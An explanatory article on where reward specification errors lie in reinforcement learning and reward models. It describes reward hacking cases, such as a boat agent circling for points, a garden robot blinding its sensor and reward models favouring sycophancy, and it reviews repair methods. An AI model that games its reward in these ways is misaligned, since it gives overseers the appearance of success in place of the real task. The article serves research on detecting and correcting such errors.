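# Are reward specification errors concentrated in rare states or spread thin?

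## What a reward specification error is and how to say where it lies

A reward specification error is a difference between the score that trains an AI system and the score its designers would give if they could write down exactly what they want. These errors arise in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and does more of whatever scored well. Designers can rarely put their aims into a formula, so they use a substitute they can compute, such as points in a game, the number of tests a program passes, or a rating from a second neural network. The substitute never matches the aim exactly. People who train and check these systems disagree about whether the mismatch lies in a handful of odd cases that score absurdly well or in a small bias present almost everywhere.

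### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

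This game illustrates most of the vocabulary. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the boat's position and speed and which targets are standing. A *policy* is the behavior of the system being trained, written as the probability of each action in each state. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here the game's points. The *true reward* is a score for what the designers want, here finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, and is usually unavailable to the training process. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward through behavior that scores badly on the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces reward hacking to a mismatch between the specification and the designers' intention.

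The same terms apply to language models. The prompt is the state, and the model's whole reply is a single action, usually called an *output*. The proxy reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to score outputs, usually on human or AI preferences between pairs of them. A *verifier* is a program or test suite that marks an output right or wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that verifiers are proxies too, because mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and unit tests for code are always incomplete. Below, *grader* means anything that assigns a proxy reward.

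### Measuring size and concentration

The error on an output is its proxy reward minus its true reward, so a positive error means that the grader scores the output too high. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, calls this difference the "reward gap" and averages its absolute value over the states and actions that a policy visits. That average is the natural measure of how much error there is, but it requires both rewards to be on the same scale. For example, if the proxy reward is 4,000 game points and the true outcome is "finished second", we have to decide how many points finishing second is worth before we can subtract.

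The average leaves open where the error lies. For that, rank the outputs by the absolute size of their error and take the worst 1 percent, counting each output by its probability under a stated policy. Concentration is the share of the total that this worst 1 percent carries:

concentration = (expected absolute error from the worst 1 percent of outputs) ÷ (expected absolute error from all outputs)

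Suppose a policy can produce 10,000 outputs, all equally likely, and two graders score them. The one-flaw grader scores 9,999 outputs correctly and gives the last one 12 points too many, so its average error is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0012 points. The half-point grader gives 5,000 outputs half a point too much and scores the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.25 points, about 200 times as large.

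The worst 1 percent is 100 outputs. For the one-flaw grader, these include the single bad output, so concentration is 100 percent. For the half-point grader, they carry 50 of the 2,500 points of error, so concentration is 2 percent. Concentration is lowest, at 1 percent, when the grader is wrong by the same amount on every output. Error is *concentrated* when most of it is in a small share of the outputs and *diffuse* when it is spread in small amounts across a large share.

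The 1 percent line is a convention, and a flaw spread evenly over 5 percent of outputs would have a concentration of 20 percent, which is neither clearly concentrated nor spread thin. Concentration also doesn't measure the size of the error. A grader that is wrong by a hundredth of a point on a single output has a concentration of 100 percent, though the error is negligible. Describing an error therefore requires both its concentration and its size, and both are defined only for a fixed policy.

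### Rarity depends on the policy

That last assumption matters a lot, as the lagoon example shows. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish, as OpenAI noted, so they hardly ever reach the circling states, and the game score looks like a decent measure of racing. The trained agent does almost nothing but circle, so under its policy the same scoring rule is wrong almost all the time.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy as a sum over states and actions of the reward for each times how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less if the future is discounted. The difference between the proxy value and the true value is therefore the sum of the reward error in each place times the number of visits, discounted in the same way. Even a huge error contributes nothing if the policy never visits it,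 but it can contribute a great deal if the policy visits it often.

Any claim that errors are rare needs a baseline, usually the *reference policy*, meaning the policy before optimization against the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a reasonable proxy relative to such a baseline. They require only that the proxy and true reward correlate over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two may differ by any amount where that policy seldom or never goes. They argue that this definition reflects how people actually write rewards, because designers picture some ordinary range of behavior and choose a score that works within it. They reject an alternative in the literature, which assumes that the proxy is never off by more than some fixed amount anywhere, because in many realistic cases the difference in certain states is arbitrarily large.

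The 10,000-output example therefore describes the two graders only while the outputs are equally likely, and they stop being equally likely once training pushes the policy toward high scores.

### Outputs, features and tasks

Even with the policy fixed, an error can be located by output or by feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points too many for every 100 words in a reply. A 300-word reply then scores 0.3 points too high, and a 500-word reply 0.5. Almost every output has some error, so the error is diffuse across outputs. But a single feature, length, accounts for all of it, and a single correction would remove it.

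The example is invented, but real reward models have this bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length first among the format features that sway reward models, which also include bold text and exclamation marks. Long responses often score high regardless of how helpful they are. Because a longer answer may also be better, one has to separate length from quality before counting this preference as an error. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. It also notes that newer reward models sometimes make the opposite error and penalize length.

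Authorship is another feature of this kind. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from practicing clinicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average. The quality of the answers cannot explain this gap, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer. The study compares each model with the average of the other judges, not with a true reward, so it measures bias relative to those judges and would miss any bias that all eight share.

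*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the feature view. It takes a list of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the proxy reward over some set of outputs. The weights measure how much the grader relies on each feature. The paper stresses that they depend on the feature list and the set of outputs as well as on the grader. The choice of policy therefore matters here too, because it changes the outputs.

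Errors can also be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. Imagine 1,000 programming tasks, each with its own test suite and 10,000 equally likely programs. Suppose every test suite wrongly accepts one program that prints the expected answers without computing anything. The flaw affects only one program in 10,000 within each task, but it occurs in every task. Now suppose that 990 of the test suites are sound and the other ten each accept 100 such programs. In both cases the pool contains 1,000 bad programs out of 10 million, so concentration across outputs is identical. But in the the second case somebody should repair ten test suites, while in the first somebody should reconsider how all of them are written.

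A statement about where error lies should therefore name both the policy and what is being counted. Error can be concentrated in a few outputs but spread across many tasks, and a few features can account for error that is spread across many outputs.

### Why the amount of error is not the amount of harm

A grader with less error is not always safer to train on. The cleanest proof goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards along the way so that a system learns faster. Some added rewards ruin the system's behavior, but Ng and colleagues identified a kind that never does.

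*Potential-based shaping* gives each state a number, its potential, which one can picture as height on a hill. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where Φ is the potential, s the old state, s′ the new one, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1, so the added reward is the new state's potential minus the old one's.

In a four-state corridor, for example, an agent starts in state 1 and must reach state 4, where the run ends. Each move loses 1 point and reaching state 4 earns 10, so the last move earns a net 9. The agent can only go right from state 1, but can go either way from states 2 and 3. The states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, as in a similar example from Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Shaping then adds 3 points to every move right and subtracts 3 from every move left. The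 last column shows a cruder scheme that adds 3 for moving right and subtracts nothing for moving left.

| Move or run | True reward | With potential-based shaping | With a plain bonus for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 (end) | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 back to 1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 back to 2 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Straight run: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
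| Run with one detour: 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

Potential-based shaping makes the reward wrong by 3 points on every move, but the best policy stays the same. Moving forward raises the potential from 0 to 3 to 6 to 9, which adds 9 points in total. A step back loses 3 points, which the agent regains when it moves forward again. Every finished run therefore gains the same 9 points, so the runs keep their order and the straight run still beats the detour by 2 points, as it should.

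The plain bonus is wrong on only three of the five moves, and by the same 3 points, so it has less error on any measure that weights the moves equally. But stepping from 1 to 2 and back now earns a net point each time, so an agent that never leaves the first two states can collect points without limit. Klassen recalls a published case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal and did not penalize riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the boat race in the same category because the points for targets acted as a shaping reward that was not potential-based.

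The result holds with discounting too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that the additions over a run sum to the discounted potential of the final state minus the potential of the starting state. The final state's term approaches zero as the run gets longer, and no policy can change the starting state. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other addition could make a worse policy the best one.

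Lamparth and colleagues observe that for chatbots and other systems graded on one reply at a time, potential-based shaping reduces to a constant shift for each prompt. A grader that adds 5 points to every reply to a given prompt has an error of 5 on each reply but still ranks the replies correctly. Reward models learn from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, which cannot reveal such a shift. Anyone who measures a reward model's error by subtracting the true rewards from its scores, without first removing the shift, may report a large, diffuse error that has no effect on training.

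Harmless errors need not take this special form. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where clean rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points respectively. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room is wrong about two of the three, but it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If the kitchen were truly worth 3 points, the proxy would wrongly prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) reports a similar threshold, at 7.774 points, for a mistaken reward for falling into a pit in a small grid world. A reward of 5 points leaves the best policy unchanged, while a reward of 20 makes the nearest pit the best destination.

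Some authors therefore reserve "misspecified" for harmful errors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the word only when the best policy for the proxy gets less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. By that standard the shaped corridor is not misspecified. Shang and colleagues prove that certain errors even speed up learning. Here, "error" means any difference between the proxy and the true reward, whether or not it does harm.

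Even a better measure of error can only partly predict harm. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in shaping and scale. A small distance limits how much true reward a policy trained on the proxy can lose, provided the comparison covers the situations that the policy ends up in. But a large distance does not imply a large loss, and they point out that no distance could guarantee this in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so training on even an absurd reward function loses no true reward.

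### Three ways to write a reward wrongly

The mistake that produced an error often determines where the error lies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty hand-written rewards into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic control, where a system steers some of the cars on a road network.

The designer can get the *weights* wrong. Suppose the true reward penalizes long commutes and hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. If the proxy includes both penalties but sets the one for acceleration too low, the error appears whenever a car speeds up. The error is spread across states but confined to one feature, much like the length bias above.

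The designer can also pick the wrong *concept*, measuring the right goal by the wrong quantity. For example, a designer who wants short commutes might reward average speed. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the two are correlated when cars follow a standard model of human driving, but the correlation can fail at a highway on-ramp. If a car on the ramp stops and never merges, the more numerous cars on the main road need not slow down, so average speed rises while the passengers on the ramp wait indefinitely. Larger policies in experiments by Pan and colleagues learned to do this. Such states are rare under human driving, so this error looks concentrated. The boat race is another example, because it used targets hit as a measure of progress.

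The last kind of error is wrong *scope*, which means measuring the right quantity over too small an area. If monitoring every road is too expensive, a city might monitor only the highways, and the system can then push congestion onto local streets. The highway measurements may be perfect, with all of the error on the unmonitored streets. What share of the total those streets account for depends on how much traffic a policy sends there.

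### What is at stake for someone checking a grader

A person checking a grader can usually have a competent human carefully score only a limited number of outputs. If the checker draws 100 outputs at random from the 10,000, about 50 will show the half-point grader's error, and the sample will give a good estimate of its size. For the one-flaw grader, the sample has only a 1 percent chance of including the bad output, so the checker will almost always find no errors. Random sampling works well for diffuse error but is close to useless for finding a single bad output, which calls for deliberate search.

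Concentrated errors and widespread ones also need different corrections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting a few transitions (moves from one state to the next) may be enough to restore the best behavior, even when the original reward leads to very bad behavior. That is encouraging if the error is concentrated and someone has located it. Correcting a length bias, however, means changing nearly every score.

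The checker also has to decide whose outputs to sample. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the outputs used for checking from those the policy produces after training on the grader. Suppose an engineer estimates a length bias on the checking sample and subtracts it. The corrected grader will show no length bias on that same sample, because the subtraction guarantees it. But the grader may still reward length, or may now reward something else, on the newly trained policy's outputs.

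## The view that errors sit in a few exploitable states

The most hopeful view of reward specification is that designers get ordinary behavior about right and miss a few loopholes. In a boat race, for example, points for hitting targets are a sensible score over most of the course but fail in one lagoon. If most faulty rewards are like this, a few corrections would produce good behavior, and the hard part is finding the loopholes.

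Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers write a proxy reward with ordinary behavior in mind. If so, designers will notice mistakes that affect ordinary behavior and miss the ones elsewhere, which is a plausible reason to expect this pattern. The researchers looked for it in several simulated tasks. For each task, they chose a base policy that behaves in an ordinary way, such as one that drives cars according to a model of human driving, and confirmed that the proxy and true rewards correlate over the states it visits. They then trained a new policy on the proxy alone. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

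| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
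| Tomato watering | Rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, the policy trained on the proxy did far worse than the base policy. It usually found states and actions with high proxy reward and low true reward that the base policy was very unlikely to reach. The view predicts this, but an imperfect correlation between the proxy and true rewards is also compatible with many small errors in ordinary states.

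### A limit on the number of bad states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) turns the view into a formal assumption that the reward is known to be correct in certain safe states and is wrong, by any amount, in at most *q* of the others. Unlike concentration, *q* doesn't depend on how often a policy visits a state. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that every error is small, because all their examples violate it. Two of these are the boat race and a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In both, the agent observes a high reward where the true reward is zero or close to it.

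Errors can do serious harm even when *q* is small. Suppose there are 100 risky states with true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and an agent can move to any of them in one step. Only two observed rewards are wrong: 1 in the worst state and 0.01 in the best. An agent that maximizes observed reward will settle in the worst state and earn a true reward of 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that two wrong states can always do this much damage, however many states there are. An agent that knows two rewards may be wrong can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which two from what it observes.

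Having few errors does help an agent that optimizes less hard. In the same example, 51 states show a reward of at least 0.5, and only one is corrupt. An agent that picks one of the 51 at random and stays there earns about 0.73 per step on average. Everitt and colleagues find this kind of randomization useful when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

Having few corrupt states also helps an agent that can learn about a state's reward from somewhere else, such as a supervisor's careful evaluation. If at most *q* of the states that supply these reports are corrupt, then more than 2*q* reports about the same state, each supplied by a different state, will always have an uncorrupted majority, so five reports are enough when two states are corrupt.

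### A garden with one bad tile

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of a single exploitable state. In a small grid, a robot waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the robot. One tile holds a bucket, which the robot puts over its head when it steps there. Every plant then looks watered, so the robot gets the maximum reward for standing still while the garden dries.

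Leike and colleagues ask how the robot could know that this is a mistake. For all it knows, the tile might be an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant. The robot cannot tell from the reward alone, so correcting the mistake requires some other source of information.

Later researchers replaced the bucket with a sprinkler that makes the plants look watered when they are not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a version with nine tomato plants and runs of 100 steps. The true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The proxy differs only by adding a reward for visiting the sprinkler tile, so its best policy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there.

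### Repairing a reward by comparing runs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also offer the most developed practical case for the view, a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. The method keeps the designer's proxy and learns something to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + *g*

Here *g* is a neural network that outputs a correction for each transition, and it starts at zero everywhere. The method then repeats four steps:

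1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and runs of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a handful of demonstrations.
3. Pair each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy, and ask which run in the pair is better.
4. Refit *g* to all the answers collected so far.

Pairing the two policies' runs exposes the loophole because training pushes the trained policy toward whatever the current reward overvalues, and the reference policy provides a run that probably does not exploit the same flaw.

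Step 4 chooses *g* by minimizing a loss with three parts. The first is the standard loss for learning from comparisons. It assumes that someone prefers run A to run B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where *d* is A's total reward minus B's. When *d* is 2, they prefer A 88 percent of the time. The loss is high when the recorded answers are improbable under the repaired reward.

Many different corrections can make the answers look probable. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run that exploits a loophole and 6 to the run that people prefer. Adding 5 points to the better run puts the two in the right order, but so does taking 5 points from the worse one. The other two parts of the loss choose between such corrections:

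- When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the loss adds a penalty for correcting either run. The penalty is the square of the run's total correction.
- When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, only a correction to the preferred run incurs this penalty. Raising the better run by 5 points costs 25 before weighting, while lowering the worse run costs nothing.

The repair with the smallest penalty therefore lowers the reward on transitions in the bad run and leaves other rewards unchanged. Both penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough contrary evidence can override them.

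This preference for lowering rewards assumes that when designers get a reward wrong, they set it too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy *over-optimistic* if no transition has a proxy reward below its true reward, and they expect people to write rewards that are either right or over-optimistic. They think this covers most of the cases in a well-known collection of specification gaming examples. The assumption doesn't limit how many errors there are, since a proxy that is too generous in every state is also over-optimistic. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs is closer to the view that errors are few, because it assumes that if the proxy puts two runs in the right order, its rewards along both of them are right.

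The garden shows why the direction of the correction matters. The reference policy waters only three of the nine plants, and early comparisons mostly favor it over a robot that stands in the sprinkler. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the standard loss alone, *g* raised the rewards along the reference policy's route, so later policies followed that route and never explored the plants on the other side of the garden. If the correction instead lowers the sprinkler's reward, the proxy's rewards for all nine plants stay in place.

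### Results on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the garden and on the larger traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations in the table above, which come from a benchmark by Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, but in this version the proxy favors low cost and the true reward measures health.

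A program with access to the true reward, rather than a person, chose between the runs in each pair, with the probabilities given by the formula above. Its labels were sometimes wrong on close pairs, but they had none of the errors a person might make by overlooking a political cost or mistaking a sprinkler for good gardening. In the garden, the method did worse when the researchers made the labels much noisier by halving every difference the program used to choose.

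The method also used many labeled comparisons. Each round took 361 in the garden and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. These came from far fewer runs, because the program compared every run of one policy with every run of the other (19 runs from each policy make 361 pairs). Still, finding a repair that changes the reward on only a few transitions may require thousands of comparisons.

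The study compared the method with five alternatives. One trained on the unrepaired proxy but penalized the policy for visiting different states from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two learned a correction to the proxy with the standard loss, again with and without the penalty.

The main results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. After two rounds of repair, the method earned more true reward than every alternative in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its policies clearly outperformed the reference policies.

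Three seeds are few for methods this unstable. A revised version of the paper adds six more for the repair method and four of the alternatives, mostly over fewer rounds. The repair method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round of the garden, pandemic and glucose tasks. Its lead was less clear in the traffic task. No alternative was significantly better than the repair method in any task once the comparisons had begun.

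Two alternative methods failed in the garden, and their failures support part of the view. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward function learned from scratch rewarded every step onto a tomato tile, including repeat visits, so the robot stayed on one plant. The standard correction method without the penalty compared sprinkler-seeking runs only with one another. It raised the rewards of three plants on the way to the sprinkler and never explored the top half of the garden. The designer's proxy already had the right reward for every plant, and both methods lost or distorted that information.

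The repair method needs a proxy that is at least partly correct. When the researchers started from a randomly initialized neural network instead of a designer's reward, the method did not reach near-optimal performance in the garden. The reference policy mattered less, since a randomly initialized one worked about as well as the original. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the important property of a reference policy is how much of the environment it covers compared with the policy trained on the proxy.

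### Where a reward is wrong and where it must be corrected

A few corrections can restore good behavior even when the reward is wrong in many states. The garden's reward is wrong in only a few states, but the pandemic task is different. Its proxy counts health and the economy but omits the political cost of restrictions, which can arise in many states, and the proxy is wrong in all of them.

Suppose a government has five possible plans. The numbers are invented.

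| Plan | Proxy reward (health and economy) | Omitted political cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Short early lockdown | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Moderate lockdown | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Long lockdown | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Strict lockdown throughout | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The proxy scores four of the five plans incorrectly and ranks the strict lockdown first, though it is actually the worst. Only the strict lockdown's score has to change to fix the choice. That score is 60 points too high, but lowering it by anything more than 10 points puts the short early lockdown first, which is the right choice. The errors on the other three plans can stay.

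Suppose the reference policy always chooses the moderate lockdown. The repair method compares it with the strict lockdown, finds that the moderate one is better, and lowers the strict one's proxy reward below 55. After this single comparison, optimizing the proxy selects the short early lockdown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With *n* options arranged this way, their method needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes *n*/2 on average, because a random pair seldom includes the one overvalued option. The proof depends only on how the two rewards rank certain options, so the proxy's values for all of them may be wrong.

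The reward can therefore be wrong in many more places than need correction. Four scores in the table are wrong, but an engineer only has to fix one to get a better decision.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim only that corrections on a few transitions "may suffice to recover optimal performance," not that the proxies in their benchmark are right almost everywhere. Their experiments measure how much true reward a policy earns after a given number of comparisons, but they don't show how many transitions needed correcting. The network *g* can change the reward on any transition, and its penalties limit the total correction along a run but not the number of transitions that share it. The success in the pandemic task could therefore have come from a large correction in a few places or a small one in thousands.

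The benchmark is also selective because it consists of proxies that researchers already knew would go badly wrong under training. Success on it therefore cannot show how often real reward functions have a few large loopholes and little else wrong.

### Where the repair stops working

The errors that a repair leaves behind can start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose new treatments add 15 points to the health benefit of the long lockdown in the table. Its proxy reward rises to 65 and its true reward to 45. The long lockdown now scores higher than the short one under the repaired proxy, even though the short one has a true reward of 55, because nobody corrected the 20-point error.

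A repair can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which the first correction leads to a policy that beats the reference policy but is not the best available. The next comparison agrees with the repaired ranking, so the method makes no further correction and never finds the better policy. Their main guarantee, which requires strong assumptions including noiseless labels, is only that the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. That policy may still be much worse than the best one.

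The method depends less on the proxy being over-optimistic than its loss function might suggest. In one test, the researchers made the garden proxy too low in places by giving it a negative reward for three of the nine plants. The method still reached near-optimal performance, though it needed more comparisons. In traffic, they removed the part of the true reward that favors speed, and one round of comparisons repaired the result. The third test used a pandemic proxy whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times lower than the true one. The researchers present this as another violation of the over-optimism assumption, but a smaller penalty makes a reward too high. By the paper's definition this proxy still looks over-optimistic, so the test adds little evidence that the method works without the assumption.

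Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained fresh policies on the finished repaired rewards for much longer than during the repair, with mixed results. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task it was near-optimal at first but eventually deteriorated. The extra training may have reached overvalued states that no earlier policy had visited, or it may have exploited mistakes in *g* itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. In either case, the corrections to the glucose reward were not enough for longer training. The researchers recommend training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

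## The view that errors are spread thin

A reward can be wrong without having a loophole. A length bias, for example, makes the score of nearly every reply slightly wrong. When a neural network learns the reward from examples, nobody chooses its scores. On this view, designers notice large mistakes that affect ordinary behavior but can easily miss an error of a tenth of a point on every reply.

### How a wrong weight spreads

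Many hand-written rewards add up several features, each multiplied by a weight. If the designer gets one weight wrong and everything else right, the error in each state is

error = (proxy weight − true weight) × feature

The traffic controller described earlier has too low a penalty for hard acceleration. If the true weight is −1 and the proxy uses −0.8, the reward is 0.2 points too high for every unit of acceleration. If half the states have one unit and half have two, the errors are 0.2 and 0.4 points, and the worst 1 percent of states accounts for about 1.3 percent of the total error, close to the minimum possible share of 1 percent. Leaving a penalty out altogether, as in the pandemic task, is the same mistake with a proxy weight of zero.

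The error from a wrong weight is spread across states exactly as the feature is. If only one state in 1,000 had any hard acceleration, the same wrong weight would put 100 percent of the error in those states. Errors from wrong weights are usually spread thin because designers mostly put weights on things that happen all the time.

The formula also covers learned rewards, which Lamparth and colleagues approximate as a weighted sum of features. A wrong weight on a feature affects every output that has that feature, though the part of the reward that the features don't explain can also contain loopholes.

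### Measuring a bias with rewritten replies

The most direct evidence that learned rewards have wrong weights comes from an experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). It studied five features of chatbot writing: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

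To separate each feature from quality, the researchers made *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of a reply that differ mainly in that feature. A language model first rewrote a reply to exaggerate the feature. When the feature was jargon, the model turned a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into "physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis." It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Each pair consists of the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so any quirks from rewriting should appear in both replies.

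For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three commercial language models acting as judges. They used two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model favors the exaggerated reply.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

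A high skew isn't an error when people have a similar preference. The models favored structured replies in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people liked them about as much, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The language models acting as judges favored sycophantic replies in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people favored them in about 50 percent.

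Over all five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4 percent. The reward models favored sycophancy about as often as people did, but on different questions, so they still disagreed with people on 40.6 percent of those pairs. Some of that disagreement may be noise in the human votes, since the majority among three voters can easily flip on a close pair.

Correlations distinguish reward models from people more clearly. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how the difference in a feature between two replies correlated with which reply was preferred. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so features that the model favored tended to count slightly against a reply with people. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in choices, so each feature is one influence among many, as we would expect if errors are spread thin.

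The likely source is a mild imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the structured reply 65.5 percent of the time when only one reply was structured, and the reply with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one had jargon. They may have chosen those replies for other reasons, such as expertise that came with technical words, but a reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the jargon itself.

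The experiment doesn't measure the size of the errors. Skew and miscalibration are based on which reply scored higher, not by how much, so they can't show how concentrated the errors are. The rewrites also exaggerate each feature, so they differ more than ordinary replies do. The results do show that the bias can be found across ordinary questions, without searching for unusual ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with further training. They took training comparisons in which neither reply had the feature, added it to the rejected reply, and kept the other reply as the preferred one. After this training, average miscalibration fell to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and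 5 for structure. The reward models had not overvalued those two features, so training on examples in which the feature always loses made the models undervalue them.

### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model can also have a bias that did not come from its preference data. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model, the *base model*, on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the base model's influence remains after this training.

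They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.) This gives a complete ranking of one-token answers, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to try. They then checked where words from two lists compiled by psychologists appeared in the ranking. One list concerns *agency*, or individual achievement, and includes "success" and "skills". The other concerns *communion*, or relationships, and includes "love" and "friends".

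The study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Google's Gemma did. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups scored love and friendship highly. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the scores depended on the question and not only on the words.

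The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models assigned to these words before any reward training. To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

More data reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. With a different data set, roughly 100,000 comparisons brought the Llama and Gemma models close together, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Two published reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve parts of the base model.

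Two reward models that rank the same answers differently cannot both match the true reward, so at least one has an error, and better preference data of the same kind might not remove it. The study cannot show which model is wrong, because nobody knows the true scores for answers to a question like "What is the greatest thing ever?" It also relies mainly on one-word answers to questions about values, so it is unknown how much the difference affects full replies on a topic such as tax law.

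### Why consistency matters more than size

Small errors everywhere sound as if they should cancel out. Whether they do depends on whether they are independent.

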